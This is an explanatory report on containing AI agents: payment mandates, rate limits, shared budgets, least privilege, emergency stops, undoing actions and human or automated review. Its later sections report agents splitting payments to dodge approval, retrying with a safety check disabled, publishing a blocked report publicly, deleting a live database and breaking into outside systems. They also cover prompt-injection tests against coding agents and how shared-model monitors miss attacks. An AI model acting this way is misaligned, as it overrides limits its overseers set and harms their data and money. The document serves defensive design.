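The user's authorization consists of two *mandates*, digitally signed records that nobody can alter without detection. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the payment mandate covers the money. A mandate is *open* while it contains only limits, and *closed* once it applies to a particular order. The first version of AP2 is described as having separate intent, cart and payment mandates, but version 0.2 works differently, according to FARIGATE, a vendor whose software checks AP2 mandates.

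AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for an agent buying a $199 pair of limited-edition shoes when the user is not present.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One allows a single pair of this exact shoe from one named merchant. The other allows a payment of up to $200 to that merchant. Both expire after an hour.
2. A trusted surface, such as a wallet app, shows these limits to the user. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the app has the mandates signed with a key that the agent cannot use. The mandates also identify the agent's own key, so nobody else can spend with them. The user can now leave.
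3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting order.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this order. Each includes a code calculated from the merchant's signed order, which would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
5. The credential provider checks the signatures, compares the price and the merchant with the user's limits, and releases a payment token.
6. The merchant checks that this is the order it created, and that the shoe and the quantity match what the user allowed.
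7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor both issue signed receipts.

If the price had risen to $201, the credential provider would have had to refuse. It must also refuse if a mandate contains a kind of limit its software does not recognize, which is the safe choice. The merchant or credential provider can then ask the user to approve the finished order herself.

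AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets a user sign other limits on which card the agent uses, when it pays, how often it may repeat a payment, and how much it may spend in total. For instance, a mandate could allow twelve monthly payments with a budget of $1,000.

These limits do not guarantee a good purchase. An attacker may still steer the agent towards a poor product, and AP2 relies on the mandate to limit the damage. In the shoe example, an attacker can do very little harm because the agent can only buy the shoe the user chose. A mandate that listed fifty acceptable pairs of headphones would let an attacker steer the agent to the worst of them.

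### Gaps in the specification

AP2's sample payment mandate limits each payment to $200 but sets no total budget, so an agent that used it for five simultaneous orders could spend $995. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But the agent is responsible for following this rule, and the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the specification does not require them to.

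The security page assigns this check to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", which is the AI model. This may be a drafting error, because the advice for developers suggests having deterministic code check each closed mandate before signing it. Deterministic code is a much better place for the check. Adding a mandatory second check by the credential provider would be better still, since it would work even if the agent's developer had made a mistake.

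The specification is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. It gives no unit for the total budget, and the example value is 1000.00. If one program writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and another reads the figure as dollars, the agent can spend a hundred times what the user approved.

One company may fill several or all of the five roles. It could then supply the agent, the screen on which the user approves the limits, and the software that enforces them. This is convenient, but one bug or intrusion could affect all three, much as a faulty shared sensor can disable both a controller and its protection system.

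AP2 also may not cover every purchase a shopper's agent makes. It is designed to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), under which the mandates apply only if both the merchant and the agent's platform support them. Lumar, which makes software for checking websites, reported that in April 2026 AP2 went to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. As of 28 July, Lumar knew of no verified production use of AP2 by a third party.

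### A card company's version

American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October 2026. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes how it works. The customer approves a record of her instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget. The system gives that record an identifier and creates a token that represents its main limits. The agent uses the token to obtain a payment credential, which replaces the customer's card number at checkout and works only within the limits she approved.

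An AP2 payment token and an American Express credential can both restrict the merchant and the amount. In AP2's autonomous purchase, the agent presents the user's limits to the credential provider only after it has an order, and the provider may share them with the card network. American Express wants the card issuer to have these limits before the agent starts to buy, which gives the issuer more time to spot something odd. Because American Express is both issuer and network, it can also check a purchase without depending on a second company.

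The two schemes also differ in how they handle mistakes. AP2 supplies signed evidence for a dispute but does not determine who pays. American Express plans to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, provided the agent is registered and has sent the customer's authenticated instructions. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), American Express may reject claims about subjective requests, such as for the "best" product. Subjective requests are also a problem for software, which can check a price against a limit but not whether a hotel is "really nice".

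ABC Money also reported that the framework had no live integrations yet, and cited a survey in which 60% of respondents worried about an agent overspending and 58% about it buying the wrong item. Spending caps work well against overspending, but they only limit the cost of a wrong purchase.

### The token bucket

A spending cap limits how much an agent can spend but not how quickly. To limit the speed, engineers often use a rate limiter called a *token bucket*. The bucket holds counters, called tokens, up to a fixed maximum. Each action uses one token, and the limiter refuses any action when the bucket is empty. A clock adds tokens at a steady rate until the bucket is full.

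Suppose an agent's bucket holds 5 tokens and gains one every ten minutes:

| Time | What happens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The bucket is full | 5 |
| 9:01 | The agent makes three payments | 2 |
| 9:20 | The clock has added two tokens | 4 |
| 9:25 | The agent requests six payments, and the limiter allows four | 0 |
| 9:30 | The clock adds one token | 1 |
| 9:31 | The agent retries one of the refused payments, and it goes through | 0 |

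The agent can only use tokens that were in the bucket at the start of a period or that arrived during it. If the bucket holds B tokens and gains r per hour, the greatest number of actions in any period of t hours is therefore

B + r × t

In the example, that is 5 + 6 = 11 payments in an hour. The bucket size limits bursts and the refill rate limits the long-run average, so a designer can set the two limits separately.

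A fixed allowance of 100 payments a day still lets an agent make 200 around midnight, 100 before and 100 after. A token bucket that holds 10 tokens, gains 100 a day and loses one per payment allows at most 10 payments at once and 110 in any 24 hours. The limiter can also count money instead of payments by removing one token per dollar, so that an $80 payment uses 80 times as much of the allowance as a $1 payment.

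### The greatest possible loss

With these limits in place, a user can calculate the most that a faulty or hijacked agent could spend before someone stops it. Let c be the cap on each payment, D the cap per calendar day, and t the hours until someone stops the agent. The payment cap and the token bucket together limit the loss to

c × (B + r × t)

The daily cap limits it to D for each calendar day that the fault touches. A fault that lasts one hour can touch two days if it starts just before midnight. In general, a fault that lasts T days can touch T + 1 of them, with T rounded up to a whole number, so the limit is

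D × (T + 1)

The greatest possible loss is the smaller of the two results. This table uses a payment cap of $200, a daily cap of $1,000 and the bucket described above.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Limit from payment cap and bucket | Limit from daily cap | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $1,200 | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| 1 hour | $2,200 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 8 hours | $10,600 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
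| 3 days | $87,400 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 30 days | $865,000 | $31,000 | $31,000 |

A cap on the size of each payment gives almost no protection on its own. Without a rate limit or a daily cap, an agent that made one $200 payment per second would spend $720,000 in an hour. The rate limit does the most to limit losses if someone notices the problem within minutes, and the daily cap does the most after that.

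Applying the daily cap to any 24-hour period instead of a calendar day would halve the maximum loss from a one-hour or eight-hour fault, to $1,000. But the loss would still grow each day the fault went unnoticed. A user who sees the payments only on a monthly statement could lose about $30,000.

Alerts shorten the delay, but an attacker may be able to keep spending below the threshold that triggers them. If the bank alerts the user when spending passes $300 in a day, a hijacked agent could spend $299 a day for a month and cost the user nearly $9,000. A non-renewing total budget limits the loss however long the fault lasts, and so does an expiry date, because the agent cannot spend with an expired mandate. With the one-hour expiry in AP2's shoe example, the maximum loss in the last row of the table would fall from $31,000 to $2,000.

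These figures are losses before any refunds. A shop may take back shoes, but a user is much less likely to recover money an agent spent on gift cards.

### Split payments and several agents

A per-payment cap fails if the agent can divide a purchase. Suppose a company requires a person to approve any payment above $200, and an agent needs a $900 printer. The payment system blocks a single $900 payment without approval but accepts five instalments of $180. The agent may discover this by trying another way to finish its task after the first attempt fails, without any malicious intent.

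A per-agent cap fails in a similar way. Twenty agents with a daily cap of $500 each can together spend $10,000 a day. They may well fail at the same time, because they probably run on the same model and may read the same malicious web page. A designer should assume that they can all fail at once, as with channels that share a common cause of failure.

A shared budget deals with both problems, because every payment by every agent counts towards one total. But the program that keeps the total has to handle simultaneous requests correctly. Suppose the budget is $1,000, the agents have spent $850, and ten of them each request $100 at the same moment. If the program checks all ten requests before recording any, each one appears to bring the total to $950, so the program approves them all and spending reaches $1,850.

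The program can prevent this by reserving the money first:

1. An agent requests a payment.
2. The program adds the amount to everything already spent or reserved. If the result is within the budget, it reserves the amount. It finishes this step before it looks at another request.
3. The payment goes ahead.
4. If the payment succeeds, the program marks the amount as spent. If the payment fails, the program releases the reservation.

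In the example, the first request brings the total to $950, and the program rejects the other nine. If a connection fails and it is unclear whether a payment went through, the program should keep the money reserved until the payment's status is confirmed. This may block a legitimate purchase for a while, but releasing the money early could let the agents spend it twice. Knight Capital's position limits did not reserve anything for unfinished orders.

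One faulty agent can still use up the whole shared budget and leave nothing for the others. Adding a smaller cap for each agent prevents this. If each of the twenty agents can spend at most $200 of the $1,000, it takes at least five faulty agents to use it all.

AP2's budget works in much the same way for a single mandate. The credential provider adds each new payment to the earlier ones and refuses it if the total would exceed the budget. But none of the limits in version 0.2 applies across separate mandates, so ten mandates with budgets of $1,000 each allow $10,000 in total. Version 0.2 also does not specify how one shopping agent could pass part of its authority to another.

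Budgets get harder to enforce when several companies handle the payments. If a user has cards with two providers and each counts only its own payments, her agents could spend $2,000 on a $1,000 budget. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, acknowledged in a draft framework that cumulative budgets may require a record shared by all the participants. It proposed "Intent Services", which would let participants register a customer's instructions and look them up before, during and after a payment. The draft was open for comment until 30 September and may lead to a specification. Until such a service exists, the user's safest option is probably to give her agents a single card with its own low limit.

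### Giving an agent only the access it needs

Under the principle of *least privilege*, a user or program gets only the permissions its current task requires. The table shows how a shop could apply it to an agent that answers customers' messages.

| Task | Broad permission | Narrow permission |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about an order | Read the whole customer database | Read this customer's orders |
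| Refund a faulty item | Use the shop's payment account | Refund this order to the original card, up to the price paid |
| Correct an address | Edit any record | Change the address on this order if it has not shipped |
| Reply | Email anyone | Reply to this customer |

How an agent's tools are built determines whether its narrow permissions hold. If the model supplies the customer number when it looks up an order, an attacker can write a message that gets it to supply another customer's number. The lookup tool should instead take the number from the customer's login, which the model cannot change. For the same reason, a tool that runs any database command is much riskier than several tools that each do one job.

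Permissions also combine. An agent that cannot issue refunds may be able to ask another agent to issue them. If an agent can edit the list of permissions, it effectively has all of them. The designer therefore has to consider everything the agent could reach through its tools and other agents.

Short-lived credentials reduce the harm from theft. A 90-day password stolen at a random point in its life remains useful for 45 days on average, and a 15-minute one for about 7.5 minutes. AP2 applies the same idea to mandates, recommending that each expire as soon as the task allows. Expiry also ends an agent's access when nobody has realized that it needs revoking. But it loses most of its value if the agent can renew the credential freely, so a separate program should check that the task is still open before each renewal.

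Many tasks consist mostly of reading, so an agent can start with read-only access. If it needs to change something, it can request a second credential for that one change. This adds a step but prevents a misunderstanding early in the task from damaging anything.

### Keeping test and live systems apart

In an invented example of how these rules work together, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that keeps crashing. The agent concludes that the database is corrupted, deletes it and starts rebuilding it. The developer loses a few minutes if the database was a copy with made-up records, but the company loses its customers' data if it was the live one.

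The developer may have told the agent not to touch the live database, but that is only an instruction. The agent may not even know that it is connected to the live one, because the two often have similar names and identical contents. Several limits outside the model would have contained the mistake:

- If the agent has only the password for the test database, it cannot reach the live one.
- If the live database refuses all connections from the machine where the agent works, a password left in a file by accident does no harm.
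- If the agent's account on the live database can read but not delete, the command fails.
- If a backup exists, the company can restore the data.

The first two are the strongest because they work whatever command the agent sends. The third fails if someone grants the account extra permissions for an urgent repair and forgets to remove them. The backup is still essential, but the company can lose up to a day's data if it backs up only once a night. The agent's credentials also must not give access to the backups, or one mistake could destroy them along with the database.

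A rate limit would have been little help, because a single command can delete a whole database. A limiter that allowed ten commands an hour would have let that command through. A useful limiter would have to count the records each command would affect and check that number before the command runs.

### Harms that cost nothing

A spending cap does not stop an agent from deleting files, publishing a private document or sending an insulting email to every customer, because none of these actions costs money. For many agents, these may be more serious risks than overspending.

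A company can set separate limits for some of these harms. It could let an agent email 20 customers or delete 50 records a day, and require approval for more. It could also make deletion reversible by hiding deleted files for 30 days before a separate program, which the agent cannot control, removes them permanently. People would then have 30 days to notice and respond instead of a few seconds, which makes the time condition from the start of the report easier to meet.

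Neither method works for secrets. One message can disclose a password or a medical record, and nobody can make the recipient forget it, so even a limit of one message a day would allow the full harm.

An agent can leak only information that it can both obtain and send, so permissions can prevent a leak by blocking either. The surest protection is to keep the secret from the agent. Both payment schemes do this with card numbers, which never need to pass through the model. A stolen AP2 payment token should be nearly useless because it works only for the order it was issued for.

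When an agent needs confidential information, the designer can restrict where it sends data. A company could also divide the work between two agents, one that reads web pages but has no access to private records, and another that has the records but cannot contact anyone outside. If the first agent can pass the second only a price or a date, and a program checks the format, instructions hidden in a malicious web page are unlikely to reach the second agent.

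It is difficult to close every route through which an agent could leak data. An agent could put a secret in a search query, or in the delivery note of an order that is well within its budget. Some tasks, such as answering a patient's questions about her own test results, require access to private records and the ability to send messages out. Narrow permissions can limit a leak to one patient's records, but they cannot rule it out. If a leak of one patient's records would be unacceptable, the clinic has to have a person check each reply before it goes out, or not use an agent for the task.

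## Stopping and correcting AI agents

A spending limit caps how much money a faulty AI agent can lose, but someone still has to stop the agent and repair the damage. The user can override the agent by correcting its instructions while it works, and can disconnect it by ending the task or removing its access to its tools.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design* that a user who notices an AI agent's mistake must usually either wait for the wrong result or interrupt the agent and lose its progress. They tested software that accepts corrections partway through a task. It finds the earliest lasting action that conflicts with the new instruction, goes back to just before it, and keeps the earlier work. In a set of 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, the software produced results about as good as starting over and discarded about a fifteenth as many completed steps. However, the tests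 used simulated tools, and the software relied on a model to identify conflicting actions.

Correcting an agent is like changing the set speed on a cruise control, because the automation stays in control and has to interpret the new instruction correctly. An emergency stop has to act on the tools and accounts the model uses, because it should not depend on the model.

### Stopping a supplier payment halfway

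Suppose a company's agent owes a supplier $12,000 and plans to pay it in two instalments. A forged email gives a new bank account for the supplier. The agent changes the supplier's record, pays the first $6,000, schedules the second for the next morning and emails the supplier a notice. It also starts a sub-agent, a second agent that handles part of the job, to pay the supplier's older invoices. An accountant then spots the forgery and presses stop. Five things have to happen:

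1. A program between the agents and their tools refuses every further action from this task, including actions waiting in a queue. This comes first because it takes effect at once and is easy to lift if the alarm was false.
2. The company revokes the agent's credentials, in case a script or scheduled job holds a copy and can bypass that program. Some services check only a credential's expiry time, so a 15-minute credential may keep working for up to 15 minutes after someone revokes it.
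3. The system stops the sub-agent, which may run on another computer with its own credentials. This requires a record of which agent started which.
4. Someone finds out what has already happened. If the sub-agent requested a payment and got no reply, the accountant has to ask the bank about it.
5. People or software undo the completed actions, or compensate for those they cannot undo.

As in a category 1 stop on a factory machine, the program may let the agent finish a very short step, such as writing one database record, because a partly written record can be worse than a complete one.

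| Action | State when the accountant presses stop | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Change the supplier's bank details | Done | Restore the old details |
| Pay the first $6,000 | The money has left | Ask the bank to recover it, which may fail |
| Schedule the second $6,000 | Waiting until morning | Cancel it |
| Email the supplier | Delivered | Send a correction |
| Pay an older invoice through the sub-agent | Unknown | Ask the bank, then cancel or try to recover the payment |

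Operators should not restart an agent just to find out what it did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that a restarted agent can repeat actions it has already taken, including irreversible ones. Giving each payment a unique reference helps because the bank can then reject a duplicate.

Software engineers often handle the last step with the *saga pattern*, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. It pairs each action with another that compensates for it, and runs the compensating actions in reverse order if the task fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes agent systems that work this way, including one that keeps a stack of executed actions. Reverse order makes sense because later actions may depend on earlier ones. But in the example, the accountant should cancel the second payment first, because the option to cancel it ends in the morning.

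An agent could also choose the corrections itself, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a model may invent the wrong correction or supply the wrong details for it. A developer can avoid this by writing a correction for each tool in advance and storing the information it will need, such as the payment number. Few systems seem to be this well prepared, as only 27 of the 435 works covered in *Always-On Agents* offered any way to roll back an agent's actions.

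### What an agent can undo

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Actions in the first class, such as reading a file, change nothing. A reversible action, such as creating a file, has an exact inverse, such as deleting that file. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but another action can make the result acceptable. For example, the agent can cancel a booked ticket for a fee or send a correction after an email. An irreversible action, such as a settled payment or the deletion of the only copy of some data, has no acceptable remedy.

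An action's class can change with time. The second supplier payment is reversible until the next morning and probably irreversible after that. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- the system has recorded the earlier state in full
- whoever wants to restore it can do so without anyone else's help
- no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

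The supplier's bank details meet the first two conditions if the system saved them and the accountant can edit the record. They fail the third because the bank has already sent money to the new account. Restoring the record prevents further payments to that account but does not recover the first $6,000.

Undoing an action can also destroy other people's work. If a colleague updates the supplier's phone number after the agent changes the bank details, restoring the whole record deletes the new number. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, restoring a saved copy erased edits that someone else had made after the agent. Merging the versions preserved edits in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had added later. The database then looked as it had before the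 agent acted, so a simple check would have reported a successful recovery.

Sorting tools into classes requires judgement. Waghmare and Sufi's list assigns 536 tools to five classes, with 115 in the most severe. When Sufi reviewed a sample, his ratings matched the list for only 75 of 148 tools, and 67 of his ratings were more severe. This shows how much the ratings depend on the reviewer's assumptions, but it does not measure the list's accuracy, because he mostly approved suggestions from an AI model. Waghmare and Sufi's software puts any action it does not recognize in the most severe class. This causes some unnecessary requests for approval, but it means a dangerous action cannot skip approval just because it has no label.

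### Delays and second approvals

Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model cannot make an agent's past actions easier to undo, because it cannot unsend an email or reverse a settled payment. Their proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but their practical advice that developers have to change the tools is sound. For example, holding every outgoing email for ten minutes makes sending it reversible during that time.

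A delay is useful only if someone reviews the pending action before the delay ends. Suppose the accountant reviews pending payments every 24 hours, and the agent may schedule one at any time. With a 6-hour delay, only a quarter of payments are still waiting when she looks. With a 24-hour delay, she can see all of them. The company can exempt small payments to known suppliers, so that the delay applies mainly to large payments and payments to new bank accounts.

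Irreversible actions can also require approval by two people. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20 of every 100 fraudulent payments. If their mistakes are independent, both approve only 4 of the 100. But if 10 of the 100 have forged paperwork that would convince anyone, and each reviewer misses 10 of the other 90 at random, both approve about 11. The second reviewer catches more fraud by using different evidence, such as phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract.

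People approving an action also need to know whether it can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a screen that marks irreversible steps, so that users don't expect a "roll back" button to reverse them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require the company's policy to explicitly authorize any action that nobody can compensate for.

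### How well people check an agent's requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

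A test with 1,053 paid software testers is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since most requests are probably safe. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% would together catch only about 25%, even if their mistakes were independent.

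The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its product needs fewer interruptions. Even so, the drop during long sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They may read a plan more carefully than the fiftieth command they are asked to approve, or plans may need changing more often than commands do. Either way, the planning stage is a good time to intervene because the agent has not yet done anything that needs undoing.

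Many users also turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

Anthropic responded by having a second model, instead of the user, review actions that could do real harm, such as shell commands. It released this "auto mode" as a preview in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. In October it announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

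In the study with paid testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, it blocked 83%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague remark as permission. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

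OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack both products with hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.8% with its automatic reviewer on. No attack succeeded against Claude with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded against it without safeguards, so little can be learned from the test about what Anthropic's reviewer adds. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

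A company could ask people to approve only the actions that are hard to undo, but this may not reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that their software would have requested approval 1,904 times. Simply asking before every change would have produced 1,895 requests.

### The engineering rules applied to agents

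| Engineering rule | Counterpart for an agent | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare inputs before acting | Confirm new bank details with a second source | Partly, since two web pages may repeat the same false claim |
| Cap the size of each action | Cap each payment | Yes for money, but not for harms without a number |
| Limit repetition | Use total budgets, and stop after repeated refusals | Yes, if every agent's actions count |
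| Yield when a person pushes back | Pause when the user sends a correction | Partly, since the user may not be watching |
| Give a person's stop command priority | Refuse all tool use after a stop | Yes, if the refusal happens outside the model |
| Provide a separate disconnect | Revoke credentials | Yes for future actions, but not for those already sent |
| Allow enough time to respond | Delay irreversible actions | Yes, and often more easily than in a vehicle |
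| Use an independent protection system | Check actions in separate software | Yes for measurable limits, less so if a model has to judge |
| Let the machine overrule the person only in one direction | Block some actions even if the user approves | Yes, if a false block does little harm |

Claude Code's automatic reviewer is an example of the last rule. It is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, much as a train driver has to follow a procedure to isolate faulty protection equipment.

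Delays also work better for AI agents than for most machines. An agent's payment to a supplier can usually wait a day, whereas an aircraft cannot pause in flight while its crew thinks.

### Actions that nobody listed

A trim motor can move the stabilizer nose-up or nose-down, and engineers can test both directions throughout its range. A coding agent that can run any command has too many possible actions to list or test this way. It can write a new program and run it, so a list of forbidden commands will always be incomplete.

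Even familiar tools can do more than they appear to. In Waghmare and Sufi's review, an AI model recommended classing a browser search tool as harmless because it only read pages, but the model missed an option that let the tool save a file. Some database commands that appear only to read data can also change it.

A designer can shorten the list by giving the agent a few narrow tools, like the shop agent that can refund only the current customer's order. This gives the designer much of the control that engineers have over a motor, but it removes the flexibility that makes a general-purpose agent useful. If an agent needs that flexibility, the designer has to restrict what its commands can reach, for example by running it on a computer with no connection to live data.

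### Authority that has no single unit

The control condition, H > M, compares two amounts in the same unit, such as degrees of stabilizer movement. An agent can spend money, delete records, reveal secrets and change other people's permissions. No common unit measures all of these, so a designer has to check the condition separately for each kind of harm. The company may be able to recover 50 deleted records from a backup, but once an agent has revealed a secret, H is zero. No positive M is acceptable in that case, so the designer has to prevent the disclosure.

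An agent that can both read private data and send data out can leak it. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recorded attacks, it would have stopped the agent for approval at all 29 harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 for the simple rule of asking before every change. The 11 additional stops all came from treating web visits as a way to leak data. The test replayed old records from one model, so nobody knows whether a person would have rejected those actions.

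### Checkers that share the agent's mistakes

If an agent and its checker use the same model, a misleading email that fools one may fool the other. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions an agent attempts is harmful, and its checker misses 10% of harmful actions in tests. If the two make unrelated mistakes, one action in 10,000 is harmful and gets through. If the checker shares the agent's misunderstanding for half of the harmful actions and misses 10% of the rest, it misses 55% of them, and about one action in 1,800 is harmful and gets through.

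Anthropic reduces one source of shared error by showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer, and the web pages the agent has read, which might contain hidden instructions. But the reviewer Anthropic described ran on Sonnet 4.6, another Claude model, so it and the agent may still share some blind spots because of similar training.

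People's mistakes can also overlap with an automatic reviewer's. In the study with paid testers, people caught about 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) it missed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some commands were hard for both to catch. Adding the testers' decisions to the reviewer's would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A model from another developer might make fewer of the same mistakes as the agent, although models often learn from similar text. Ordinary software that checks a payment against a limit does not share a model's misunderstandings, but like the simple monitors in runtime assurance, it works only for dangers that someone can define and measure.

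### Ways around a limit

A trim motor that reaches a mechanical stop stays there, but an AI agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle and look for another way to finish its task. Anthropic reports that when Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, an agent failed a safety check and tried again with the check turned off. Persistence without malice was enough to produce both cases. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in security tests had broken into the systems of outside organizations.

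An agent that keeps trying is more likely to get a harmful action past an imperfect checker. If a checker misses 17% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three times has a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting at least one through. After 20 attempts, the chance is about 98%. Real attempts are not independent, because a checker that blocks one route will often block a similar one. Even so, a designer should not judge a checker by its success against a single attempt.

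Claude Code hands control back to the user after an agent's actions are refused three times in a row or 20 times in a session. If no user is present, it stops. These limits resemble the lockout on a recloser and interrupt an agent that keeps trying the same thing. They also let the agent recover from a false alarm, because it can look for a safer method after one refusal. But 20 is a high limit for an agent that tries to delete live data, and a designer could require a person's approval after the first refusal of an irreversible action.

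Limits are also stronger when they block an outcome instead of one route to it. For example, a rule against one file-sharing site leaves the others available, whereas a network that permits connections only to approved addresses blocks them all.

### The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC TS 8200

The EU AI Act's *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to intervene or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and remain aware of people's tendency to rely on it too much. For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

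These abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no time limit for a stop and does not explain how to reverse an output that has already had irreversible effects. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, so the article may not apply to it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems on the market by the new dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery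 Regulation cover the section of the Act that contains Article 14.

ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (April 2024), sets two conditions for controllability. The system must show its state to the controller, who may be a person or another external agent, well enough to be controlled. It must also accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system that can no longer receive or execute feasible instructions is in an "out of control state".

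TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or a loss of control, and it classes uncertain states as unsafe. By that definition, stopping the supplier-payment agent is not enough to reach a safe state. The second $6,000 would still go out in the morning, so the accountant has to cancel it. Nobody yet knows whether the sub-agent's payment went through, so the accountant also has to find out from the bank.
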